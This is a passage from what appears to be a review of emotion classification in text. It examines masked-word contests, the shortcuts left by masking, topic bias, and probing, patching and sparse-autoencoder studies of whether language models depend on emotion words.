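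### How the winning system predicted the missing word

The winners, Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich (2018), in *Amobee at IEST 2018*, treated the task partly as one of predicting words. They trained a language model on five billion tweets and used it to calculate how probable each contest tweet would be with different words in the gap. Each emotion e had a list of candidate words W_e, such as "happy", "happier" and "joyful" for joy. If p(w) is the probability of the whole tweet with word w in the gap, the probability of emotion e is

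P(e) = max_{w in W_e} p(w) / Σ_{e′} max_{w in W_e′} p(w).

So each emotion is represented by its best-fitting word, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. Rozental and colleagues illustrate this with "I'm [mask] than you" and three emotions:

| Emotion | Best candidate | Log probability of the tweet | Probability of the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | "happier" | −19.7 | 0.900 |
| Anger | "angrier" | −21.9 | 0.100 |
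| Surprise | "surprise" | −27.6 | 0.0003 |

The sentence describes no event, yet the method gives joy a 90% probability. The word before "than" should be a comparative like "happier" or "angrier", and "happier than you" is the more common phrase. None of the surprise words fits the grammar.

A small network that used only such predictions, from this model and a version of it trained further on the contest tweets, scored 0.637 on the development set, compared with 0.601 for the baseline. The full system combined 128 copies of a larger network that also used the team's earlier emotion classifiers. Rozental and colleagues describe the contest as a mixture of sentiment classification and word prediction, and the organisers make a similar point in a footnote.

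A language model can use a description of an event to predict a word, so this approach doesn't rule out some knowledge of events. But errors made by another system suggest that grammar mattered a good deal. Proisl and colleagues, who came tenth, recovered many of the original tweets and worked out how their system classified each masked word:

| Masked word | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Surprise |
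|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "surprised" | 7% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 74% |
| "surprising" | 2% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| "disgusted" | 14% | 53% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 19% |
| "disgusting" | 3% | 79% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 5% |

The system made different mistakes on "surprised" and "surprising", although both express the same emotion. When it got "surprising" wrong, it mostly predicted sadness or disgust, probably because "it's sad that" and "it's disgusting that" are common phrases and "it's angry that" is not. It more often mistook "disgusted", which usually describes a person, for surprise or anger. The system seems to have first narrowed the options to words that fitted the grammar, which requires no understanding of what happened.

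Proisl and colleagues also trained the same network on texts that contained at least one of eight emotion words from the list of 21, whether or not "that", "because" or "when" came next. They had about 159,000 of these texts for each emotion, roughly six times as many as the organisers provided. The network scored 0.551 on the contest's test set, compared with 0.664 when trained on the official tweets. Adding the missing emotion words raised the lower score only to 0.570. Proisl and colleagues think the official tweets were more useful because they were more likely to describe a cause. The official tweets may also have helped by teaching the network which emotion words tend to appear before "that", "because" or "when".

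### Cues that masking leaves behind

The most reliable cue left after masking came from a bug in the organisers' program, which didn't check for a space before an emotion word. It turned "unhappy because" into "un[mask] because" and labelled the tweet joy. The runners-up, Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, found this when they plotted their network's internal vectors for the test tweets (*IIIDYT at IEST 2018*, 2018). A small, separate cluster contained only joy tweets, and all of them had "un" before the mask. In the training set, 5,822 of the 5,827 tweets with this pattern were labelled joy. In the test set, 1,115 of 1,116 were, and the exception had originally said "unsurprised".

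More than a fifth of the joy tweets in the test set were therefore about someone being unhappy. A program could get these tweets right by learning to link "un" with joy, but a person who recognised "unhappy" and answered "sadness" would be marked wrong. The winning system had an input that recorded whether the mask had a prefix. The effect on overall scores was small because these tweets made up only 4% of the test set. A single network of the kind the runners-up used was 69.5% accurate, and would be about 68.3% accurate without these tweets. Balazs and colleagues suggest masking the whole of "unhappy" and labelling such tweets as sad or angry.

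Other cues came from set phrases, which could reveal the missing word without revealing the writer's emotion. Every system labelled a tweet asking to borrow "the first fast and [mask]" as anger. The missing word was "furious", but the tweet was about the film *The Fast and the Furious*. "Why am I not [mask] that" pointed to surprise, although the writer was saying that they weren't surprised.

One participant noticed that some tweets also kept words that suggested an emotion, because the organisers had removed only the words they had searched for. "Depression" appears in a sadness tweet that every system got right, and "ew" in a disgust tweet. Emoji gave similar clues. The runner-up team's network correctly classified 76.6% of tweets with emoji and 68.0% of tweets without. When the team deleted the crying-face emoji from the tweets that had it, accuracy on those tweets fell from 84% to 72%.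 But training without any emoji lowered overall accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, since most tweets had none.

None of these cues alone explains the high scores. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the systems may have used subtle regularities, such as the function words ("it", "so", "not") near the mask. The results for "that" and "surprising" fit this explanation. A direct test would give a system only the two or three words on each side of the mask. If its score hardly changed, the description of the event could not have contributed much.

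### Why people scored lower

Language models are trained to predict missing words, which people rarely practise. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess how web texts continued, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than average. The gap between people and models was considerably smaller for tokens that were whole words. The small model's higher score doesn't show that it understood the texts better than the participants did.

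The people in the emotion study also lacked information that the systems had. The systems had learned from 153,383 labeled tweets that about one in six was labeled disgust. People guessed disgust only 6% of the time. When the missing word was "disgusted" or "disgusting", they answered "anger" 195 times and "disgust" 92 times. Counting anger and disgust as the same emotion would raise people's accuracy from 47% to 53%, but the winning system's only from 72% to 74%.

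Many of these mistakes were reasonable answers. Proisl and colleagues quote a tweet by someone who wakes up "[mask] because I know you doin me wrong". The missing word was "disgusted", but "angry" fits just as well. Klinger and colleagues' examples include the same tweet about a "miserable day" twice, once labelled anger and once joy, so no system could get both right.

The study's quality check also suggests that people understood the tweets better than 47% implies. One of the organisers labelled about 5% of the tweets in advance, and the study excluded anyone who agreed with those labels less than 70% of the time. The remaining participants therefore agreed with another careful reader on these tweets much more often than they agreed with the missing words. However, the check tweets may have been unusually clear.

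*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a more recent masking test, has the same problem. It masked emotion words in more than 33,000 Reddit posts where writers described their own feelings with phrases such as "I feel" and "I am". The posts averaged 259 words, so they gave far more context than a tweet. There were 251 possible emotion words, and models had to supply the exact one. RoBERTa did so 31.8% of the time, and the far larger GPT-4o 31.3%. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help GPT-4o and made most of the others worse.

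RoBERTa probably did so well because it was pretrained to fill in masked words. Shu and colleagues also used EmoLex to compare the predicted and original words by the basic emotions and the positive or negative feeling associated with them. On that measure, GPT-4o identified the emotion better than RoBERTa, with an F1 of 0.711 compared to 0.658, although it was no better at guessing the word.

Words other than the writer's own were often good answers too. Three emotion experts compared GPT-4o's word with the writer's, without knowing which was which, in 213 posts where the two suggested different emotions. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. The experts often disagreed, so neither word was clearly better overall.

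Word guessing may not fully explain the gap between people and machines, because people also do poorly with complete texts. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labeled the emotions in their own social media posts. Other people read the unmasked posts and scored a macro-F1 of 0.28 to 0.32 over 28 labels, while large language models scored 0.40. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than other readers. This task was harder than the contest because it had more labels, but the results suggest that low human scores are normal when the correct answer is what the writer had in mind.

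### Topic bias

Masking also leaves a text's topic in place. If most of the funeral texts in a collection are sad, a classifier can learn to label every funeral text "sadness". It would then mislabel "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt", whose writer felt proud. In *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023), Wegge and Klinger examined how common such links between topic and emotion are and whether classifiers depend on them.

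They argue that the links come largely from how researchers collect texts. Searching particular hashtags or forums brings in particular topics. Asking people to describe an event that made them feel a given emotion has a similar effect, because people tend to recall important events. When asked about sadness, for example, many will describe a death rather than a minor disappointment like a cancelled picnic.

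Wegge and Klinger used a program to group the texts in each collection by similarity, and named each group after its most typical words. In ISEAR, death was linked to sadness, accidents to fear, exams to joy, and both alcohol and animals to disgust. Two of ISEAR's ten groups were named "shame" and "fear", and were linked to those same emotions. So some of the topics probably consisted partly of emotion words, which makes it harder to separate topic shortcuts from emotion-word shortcuts.

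To test classifiers, they removed one topic from the training data, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest, and compared its F1 on the topics it had seen with its F1 on the missing one. They repeated this for every topic, so that each was familiar in some runs and unfamiliar in another, and the comparison doesn't depend on some topics being harder than others.

They also tried to make the classifier rely less on topic, using a method called gradient reversal. They added a second output to the network, which learned to predict the topic. During training, the signal from this output reached the shared part of the network with its sign reversed. The shared part therefore learned to reduce

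L_emotion − λ L_topic,

where each L is the error on that task and λ, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. In other words, it learned features that helped to predict the emotion but made the topic harder to predict.

| Collection | Familiar topics | New topic | Familiar, with reversal | New, with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR (event reports) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| enISEAR (event reports) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
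| crowd-enVENT (event reports) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tales (fairy tales) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SSEC (tweets, mostly political) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

F1 was lower on new topics in every collection, by nine points in ISEAR and by one to five points in the others. This effect is modest, and some of it may reflect missing knowledge rather than a shortcut, because a classifier that has never seen a text about exams has had no chance to learn which exam results please people.

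Gradient reversal helped with new topics in ISEAR and crowd-enVENT, but not in the other three collections. The ISEAR result is hard to interpret because F1 also rose on familiar topics, where a topic shortcut should have helped. Much of this may be due to the classifier trained without the topic of death, which did much worse on every topic, including those it had seen. Gradient reversal largely fixed that, either by removing a topic shortcut or perhaps by making an unstable training process more reliable.

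On SSEC, gradient reversal halved the score. Wegge and Klinger conclude that the classifier had depended so heavily on topic that too little other information remained. But without gradient reversal, the classifier did almost as well on new topics as on familiar ones, which is surprising if it depended on topic. Gradient reversal may instead have disrupted its training.

They also tried a simpler remedy, replacing the ten most typical words of each topic with dots. For theft, these included "stealing", "robbers" and "cash". F1 on new topics stayed at 0.59 in ISEAR and fell from 0.69 to 0.54 in enISEAR. Removing such words often removes the description of the event. One ISEAR text reports the unexpected death of a close friend. A classifier trained without texts about death labelled it joy. With the topic words removed, the label was disgust, and with gradient reversal it was sadness.

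Topic may have mattered less in the 2018 contest. Proisl and colleagues expected it to help, but giving their network a description of each tweet's topic made no significant difference. The network may still have used topic, since it could have inferred it from the words.

### What a better test would need

A classifier that scores well on masked text can do without the masked word, but the score doesn't show what it used instead. A bad score is just as ambiguous, because the rest of the text may not reveal the missing word. A better test would use labels that don't depend on the missing word and include only texts from which several readers could recover the emotion. It would also leave no gap in the sentence, because the grammar around a gap can narrow down the answer.

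Emotion and topic would also have to vary separately. Keeman does this by setting stories about each of eight emotions in the same six kinds of situation, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) spreads each emotion over three topics. Even this doesn't remove every lexical cue. In *World Properties without World Models*, averaged word vectors were enough to identify which of 12 unnamed emotions a story was about in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

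Researchers could therefore run a method like this on any new test set and use its score as a baseline. They could also test classifiers on pairs of texts in which the same words describe different events, like the two sentences about the bully and the son. A classifier that labels both texts correctly must have used some information about who did what.

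## Do large language models still depend on emotion words?

Most of the classifiers that did badly without emotion words were small networks fine-tuned on labelled texts. Large language models learn from far more text, including many descriptions of events and how people felt about them, so they may depend less on emotion words. Researchers have tested this by examining models' internal activations and by asking models to name emotions. The activations contain a lot of information about emotion even when a text has no emotion words, but the models' answers are often wrong.

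### Probing stories without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which*, a March 2026 paper by Keeman, used 96 short stories without emotion words, 12 for each of eight emotions. One conveys grief through a kitchen table set for two, an untouched plate, and a man's photo next to a small urn. The study also used 96 neutral texts on the same topics and 80 texts with emotion words. Those 80 came from crowd-enVENT, a collection of people's descriptions of events that made them feel an emotion.

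The six models were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion, each in two versions. The base version only continues text, while the instruct version has further training in following instructions. Each model received two worked examples and then a text to classify. Keeman recorded the activations at the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to name an emotion, and trained probes on them. Each probe's score comes from texts left out of its training. These are the AUROC scores at the best layer:

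| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

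The probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly within the first 9% to 38% of a model's layers. On texts without emotion words, their scores for telling the eight emotions apart were 4.6 to 6.7 points below perfect in the 1-billion-parameter models and 1.1 to 1.9 points below in the larger ones.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks stories, so a value of 0.933 does not mean that the probe was right 93% of the time. Suppose a probe scores all 96 stories for grief. At 0.933, the average grief story scores below about six of the 84 non-grief stories, and at 0.989 it scores below about one. With random guessing, it would score below 42. The chance level for AUROC is therefore 0.5, and the 12.5% given in the paper is the chance level for accuracy with eight labels.

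Keeman concludes that the models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects whether a text is emotional without needing emotion words, and another that identifies the emotion and partly relies on them. But a single mechanism could produce the same scores, because choosing between "emotional" and "neutral" is easier than choosing among eight emotions, so models would reach a perfect score on it first.

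Training a probe on one set of texts and testing it on the other was more informative. Probes trained only on texts with emotion words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the stories without them. A probe that had only learned to detect words like "devastated" would have scored about 0.5, so the models must represent the two kinds of text in partly similar ways. Probes trained on the stories scored even higher on the texts with emotion words, between 0.92 and 0.96.

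### Could other words explain the result?

The paper states that these findings disprove the idea that models only spot keywords. The findings show that the probes didn't need words like "grief" or "furious", but a probe could still learn to associate a word like "urn" with grief. Keeman checked the stories against lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus some positive and negative words. Such lists contain few nouns like "urn".

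A stronger check would compare the probes' score with that of a simple classifier trained on the words of the stories, but the paper has no such baseline. Such a classifier would probably score well above chance, since averaged word vectors recovered much of the emotion in similar stories in *World Properties without World Models*.

Keeman tested whether the probe was responding to vivid writing by using 24 detailed descriptions of things like watchmaking and cave formations, matched to the emotional stories in length and richness. A probe on the smallest instruct model gave them an average 4% probability of being emotional and classified none as emotional. This rules out vividness as the main explanation. However, the descriptions also left out conflict, danger and relationships between people, so the probe could still have relied on words connected with those.

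The study spread each emotion over three topics. Grief, for example, appeared in stories about bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, so a probe could not identify it just by recognising bereavement. But each emotion had only four stories per topic, and the test stories came from the same topics as the training stories. A probe tested on one bereavement story had usually been trained on others. Training on two topics and testing on the third would have been a stricter test.

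A separate analysis tested whether, across topics, stories about the same emotion had more similar activations than stories about different emotions. None of its 48 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. With so few stories, the analysis had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so this result doesn't show that the models represented topic rather than emotion.

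It is also hard to attribute the loss of a few points to the missing emotion words, because members of the public wrote the texts with emotion words, while one clinical psychologist, Keeman, wrote the stories without them. In four of the six models, the texts' activations clustered more by set than by emotion. Adding emotion words to the same stories would have isolated the words' effect. No independent readers checked which emotion each story conveyed.

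### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Suppose a model answers "rage" for one text and "grief" for another. The researcher runs the model on the first text and saves its activation at one layer. They then run it on the second text, replacing the activation at that layer with the saved one. If the answer changes from "grief" to "rage", the saved activation contained something that determines the answer.

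*Whether, Not Which* reports detailed results for three of the models. Patching between texts with emotion words succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases, and patching between stories without them in 45% to 62.5%. The chance level was 12.5%. The activations therefore affect the answers, though less reliably when the texts have no emotion words.

Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into the models as they processed stories without such words. This succeeded in seven of eight cases when the two texts conveyed the same emotion, and in all 17 when they conveyed different ones. Keeman argues that the copied activations carry only a general signal that a text is emotional, which helps the model identify the story's emotion.

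That explanation depends on what counts as success, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the text that supplied the activation. By that definition, a successful patch from a rage text made the model more likely to answer "rage" for a grief story, so the patch carried a specific emotion. Keeman's conclusion follows only if success meant answering "grief". The experiment is therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms.

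The best layers for patching were also mostly in the second half of the network. At the position where a model is about to answer, a late activation may already represent the chosen answer, so copying it would change the output regardless of how the model reached that answer.

In another experiment, Keeman disabled parts of each model one at a time. In the smallest instruct model, switching off attention in layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on stories without them. Only one of its 16 attention layers was critical for the texts with emotion words, while 12 were critical for the stories. A layer counted as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20% without it. In the 9-billion-parameter instruct model, no single layer was critical for either.

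We would expect this if emotion words give a small model a shortcut that uses little of its network. A simpler possibility is that the model is less confident about stories without emotion words, so any damage more easily changes an answer that only narrowly beat the alternatives.

### A larger set of stories

Keeman released AIPsy-Affect, a set of 192 paired stories, in April 2026. It is twice as large and covers six kinds of situation instead of three topics. It also has 48 stories with milder emotions and 48 vivid neutral descriptions. The neutral story in each pair keeps the characters, setting and approximate length of the emotional one. A probe that tells the two apart cannot be using emotion words, although it could still use words like "died".

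The paper presents the set for other researchers to use and reports no new probe results, but it tests a small classifier, a compressed version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions comments to choose among seven labels. The classifier gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for the milder stories and 0.24 for the neutral versions. But it named the right emotion in only 10 of the 192 emotional stories (5.2%). Its accuracy was 82.5% on a comparison set with emotion words.

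The 5.2% score makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Choosing among its seven labels at random would be expected to score 14.3%, but one of those labels is "neutral", which is never correct for these stories, and the classifier gave it an average probability of 0.56. The other six labels don't cover all eight emotions in the stories, so the score also depends on which substitutes counted as correct. When the classifier did detect emotion, it tended to favour disgust, whatever the story was about.

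Even so, the fall from 82.5% is very large, and fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned classifiers depend heavily on emotion words. But it doesn't show that large language models understand the stories better than this classifier, because Keeman trained the probes in the earlier study on the same kind of stories as the test stories, while the classifier had learned from short Reddit comments. Training the same kind of probe on the classifier's activations would give a fairer comparison.

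### Finding the features that affect an answer

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) provides better evidence about which information models use, by studying their activations with sparse autoencoders. A single number in a model's activations is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Each feature tends to correspond to something more specific.

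If h is the original activation, the autoencoder computes the features z and a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the features multiplied by a constant β, so it rewards the network for using few of them.

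The researchers used existing autoencoders for seven Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The models chose among anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise for 9,870 texts from four collections in which the writers had named their own emotions. For each emotion, the researchers took the most active features, set them to zero one at a time, and measured how much the model's score for that emotion changed. They kept the features with the strongest effects on particular emotions, an average of 251 per model.

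These features influenced the answers. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing an emotion's features from a late layer could overturn around 80% of previously correct answers. The effect varied between emotions. Fear had an average of 34 features, each of which changed its score by about 1.04, while disgust had 72 that each changed its score by only 0.28. Disgust features also tended to be active at the same time as anger features. Copying disgust features into the model's processing of another text often made it answer "anger".

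They then tried to improve the answers by steering, which means changing activations while a model runs. They learned one multiplier for each selected feature from 400 training texts per emotion, without changing the model's parameters. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.70, with the largest gain for disgust, from 0.42 to 0.68. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised macro-F1 to only 0.66.

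The models had useful information about emotion that their ordinary answers did not fully reflect. Some of the gain from steering may come from learning how anger and disgust are labeled in these collections. On two other collections, steering with the same multipliers raised macro-F1 by only about 0.05.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the gain depended on lexical cues. They removed every text containing a word or two-word phrase that was strongly correlated with a label, then balanced the emotions, which left 1,332 texts. Macro-F1 on these texts was 0.54 without steering and 0.65 with steering at the same multipliers as before. The gain was about as large as on the full range of texts, so these cues cannot explain it.

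Without steering, removing the texts with the strongest cues lowered the score only from 0.60 to 0.54, which suggests that the models did not depend heavily on those cues. The comparison isn't exact, because balancing the emotions can itself change macro-F1. The filter also catches only words and phrases common enough to show a strong correlation. Rare emotion words could remain, and so could many weak cues that together point to one emotion.

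### How accurately do models name emotions?

Models can do badly at naming emotions even when emotion words are present. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) tested seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 GoEmotions comments, each with one of 28 labels, including neutral. When the prompt did not list the labels, macro-F1 was between 0.09 and 0.20, and 19% to 49% of the answers did not match any label. For "Btw–I love your flair!", labeled love, the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State".

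Listing the labels in the prompt raised macro-F1 to between 0.21 and 0.29 in the six larger models but lowered it in the smallest one. The list barely changed how the larger models' activations grouped the comments, so it seems to have mainly helped them put their answers in the required words.

Probes recovered a lot of information about the 28 labels from the same models. But when Iyer and colleagues grouped the activations automatically, without the labels, the activations split most clearly into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Fear and nervousness often ended up in the same group, as did grief and sadness. A probe can learn to use a faint difference between two emotions even though the model's own answer may depend more on the stronger difference between positive and negative.

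Many of these comments contain emotion words, so the low scores show that a low score on text without such words could have causes other than their absence. The scores don't measure what happens when the words are missing.

#### The EXPRESS benchmark

EXPRESS has a similar limitation. In this collection of Reddit posts, Shu and colleagues masked words that writers used for their own feelings, but other emotion words remain. In one post, the writer describes how they feel after getting a film role. The masked word is "afraid", but the writer later says they are "scared". A model could answer correctly by giving a synonym for "scared".

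GPT-4o gave the writer's exact word 31.3% of the time, and only 36.4% of the time when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. Common mistakes included "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified", which name the right emotion at the wrong strength. The models also used words like "anxious" and "overwhelmed" more often than people did.

With the same help, GPT-4o chose a word that matched the writer's on all ten EmoLex labels (eight emotions plus positive and negative feeling) 43.6% of the time. This test is still demanding, because one mismatch makes the whole answer wrong.

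The three experts compared GPT-4o's words with the writers' and all made the same choice for only 36% of the posts. Their most common reason for preferring the writer's word was that it fitted other words in the post better, and their most common reason for preferring the model's was that it was suitably specific. A model may therefore score badly on EXPRESS while giving answers that many readers would accept.

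#### Seeing emotion in neutral text

If a model recognised emotion only through emotion words, it should answer "neutral" too often. Several older models instead answered "neutral" too rarely. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, on about 20,000 tweets and Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled neutral. The five models labelled 63% to 90% of the tweets and 72% to 91% of the comments as positive or negative. Models fine-tuned on each collection made this mistake with only 27% of the tweets and 21% of the comments.

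GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative because it inferred that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. This mistake comes from reading too much into the situation. GPT-3.5 also labelled a headline as positive because the headline described some Americans as "courageous", which looks more like reliance on a lexical cue.

Chen and colleagues found that such errors were correlated with words from many categories, which suggests that models may rely on a much broader range of words than those that name emotions. But their method makes the correlations look stronger than they are. For each category, they grouped texts by how many of its words each text contained, then gave every text its group's error rate, which removes most of the variation between individual texts. The results also don't show that the words caused the errors. Some of the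 errors may be labelling problems, since GoEmotions annotators chose "neutral" when they were unsure.

### Hidden emotion is a different problem

In May 2026, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on items written in both Chinese and English. In one task, the models had to identify an emotion that a speaker was openly expressing. In another, they had to identify one that a speaker was concealing behind sarcasm, politeness or passive aggression. A further task asked how someone would probably feel in a described situation, with no explicit sign of the emotion. Each task had 60 items, and the models chose from 62 emotions. These are the accuracies in per cent, with averages calculated from the published scores:

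| Task | GPT-5, Chinese | GPT-5, English | Average of nine models, Chinese | Average of nine models, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed emotion | 66.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 51.4 |
| Hidden emotion | 57.6 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| Emotion predicted from a situation | 55.6 | 55.0 | 48.5 | 43.1 |

All nine models did worse on hidden emotion than on openly expressed emotion in both languages. GPT-5's score fell only nine points in Chinese, or five or six items, so that drop on its own could reflect the choice of items. Its score fell 28 points in English, but this may be partly a translation problem, because the researchers chose the list of emotions with Chinese expression in mind.

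Text that hides an emotion can still contain emotion words. In one item, a woman discovers that her husband has been deleting messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and the ex are "chatting so happily" and offers to leave him to it. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger, but "happily" suggests joy, so her remark resembles misleading text more than implicit text.

Items that express an emotion openly don't always contain an emotion word either. In one of them, the writer is new to a city, and colleagues stop talking when they see the writer coming. The writer feels like an outsider and a "drifting waterweed", and the correct answer is loneliness. The gap between the first two rows of the table therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing emotion words.

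Predicting an emotion from a situation is closer to the question. In one item, an 18-year-old comes home to find her brother's friends laughing at an old video of her performing as a princess. The correct answer is shame or embarrassment. GPT-5 got about 55% right in both languages, far above chance with 62 options. Some of its errors may be near misses, and 13 of the 60 items had more than one correct emotion to identify. In English, models did much better on average on this task than on hidden emotion, which also suggests that the two require different abilities.

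### Why probes and answers give different impressions

A probe score close to 1 and an answer score below 0.6 can both be accurate descriptions of the same model. Part of the reason is what the scores measure. AUROC depends only on how texts rank for each emotion, while a model's answer depends on which emotion has the highest score for one text. Suppose a model gives these scores to four texts:

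| Correct label | Score for disgust | Score for anger | Model's answer | Answer after adding 1.5 to disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 3.0 | 4.0 | Anger | Disgust |
| Disgust | 2.5 | 3.5 | Anger | Disgust |
| Anger | 1.0 | 5.0 | Anger | Anger |
| Anger | 0.5 | 4.5 | Anger | Anger |

Both disgust texts have higher disgust scores than both anger texts, and both anger texts have higher anger scores than both disgust texts, so the AUROC is 1 for each emotion. But the model answers "anger" for all four texts, so it is right only half the time. Raising all the disgust scores by the same amount fixes every mistake without adding any information about the texts. The steering experiment probably worked partly this way, since its largest gain was for disgust, which the models had often confused with anger.

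A probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns from labelled examples of the task, while a prompted model has to infer what each label means with few examples or none. The probe can learn which differences matter in a particular dataset, including lexical cues that the model would not normally use to answer. Keeman's probes learned from stories by the same author as the test stories.

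The number of labels also matters. Keeman's probes chose between two or eight options, while the models in the behavioural studies had up to 28, 62 or 251. With more labels, more of them are close in meaning, and if the correct label is "terrified", exact scoring counts "afraid" as just as wrong as "happy". Even Shu and colleagues, who used only six emotions, point out that a text labelled disgust may also express anger. When labels overlap, some of a model's errors may be reasonable readings of the text.

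The choice of texts also affects the results. Keeman wrote stories to convey one strong emotion clearly, so they are easier than much ordinary writing. The rephrased texts on which ChatGPT did so badly are harder, because annotators kept editing them until BERT failed. Neither set shows how often a model would misread ordinary messages without emotion words.

Large language models probably depend less on emotion words than the older classifiers did. The probes transferred to stories without these words, and the models' answers became only slightly less accurate when researchers removed the texts with the strongest lexical cues. Emotion words probably still help the models distinguish similar emotions, and the models may use other lexical cues when those words are absent.

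The dependence may also be weaker in current models than in the ones tested. The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5, date from 2025, and even Iyer and colleagues, writing in November 2026, used models from 2024. Removing emotion words reduced performance less in Keeman's larger models than in the smallest ones. In EXPRESS, the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters guessed 7.8% of the words correctly, while the one with 27 billion guessed 26.8%.

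## Does reasoning about events help?

When a text has no emotion words, a classifier must infer the emotion from the event. To help, many researchers have added a step in which the system first judges how the person involved would evaluate the event. These judgements reveal a lot about the emotion when people make them, but systems that make the judgements themselves have gained little from the extra step. Some have done worse than systems that go straight from the text to the emotion.

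### Appraisal theory

Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, compare "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". Both report a death in the same words, but the tyrant's death suggests relief and the dog's suggests sadness. Appraisal theory explains the difference by how the writer evaluates each death, such as whether it is pleasant or consistent with their goals.

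In 1985, the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth described 15 emotions using six dimensions of appraisal: how pleasant the event is, who is responsible for it, how certain the person is about what is happening, how much attention they give it, how much effort they expect it to take, and how far circumstances control it. Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020), in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, reproduce the scores for seven emotions, including these six:

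| Appraisal | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | −1.46 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Own responsibility | 0.09 | −0.36 | −0.94 | −0.17 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Uncertain | −0.46 | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.73 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Attention | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Effort | −0.33 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Controlled by circumstances | −0.21 | 1.15 | −0.96 | 0.59 | −0.29 | −0.07 |

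Anger and sadness are almost equally unpleasant. They differ most in the last row, because sad people tend to think nobody could have changed the event, while angry people tend to blame someone else. Guilt and shame have similar scores throughout, so these dimensions would often not be enough to tell them apart.

Hofmann and colleagues trained a classifier to answer seven yes-or-no questions based on these dimensions. One of their texts is about a kitten that escaped late in the evening and that the family thought was lost. Another is about a dog that died after an illness. The classifier gave these answers:

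| Question about the writer | Lost kitten | Dead dog |
|---|---|---|
| Did they want to give the event more attention? | Yes | Yes |
| Were they certain about what was happening? | No | Yes |
| Did they need mental or physical effort to deal with it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they find it pleasant? | No | No |
| Were they responsible for it? | No | No |
| Did they feel in control of it? | No | No |
| Did they think nobody could have changed it? | Yes | Yes |

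Using only these answers, another network correctly chose fear for the kitten and sadness for the dog. The only difference is certainty, since a missing kitten may still come home but the dog's owner knows what has happened.

### Early systems

In *Detecting Implicit Expressions of Sentiment in Text Based on Commonsense Knowledge*, Balahur, Hermida and Montoyo (2011) use the example "I'm going to a family party because my mother obliges me to" to show how they turned a sentence into a chain of actions for EmotiNet, their database of situations and emotions.

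1. A program extracted an agent, an action and an object from each part of the sentence: (I, go, family party) and (mother, oblige, me). The researchers corrected its output by hand.
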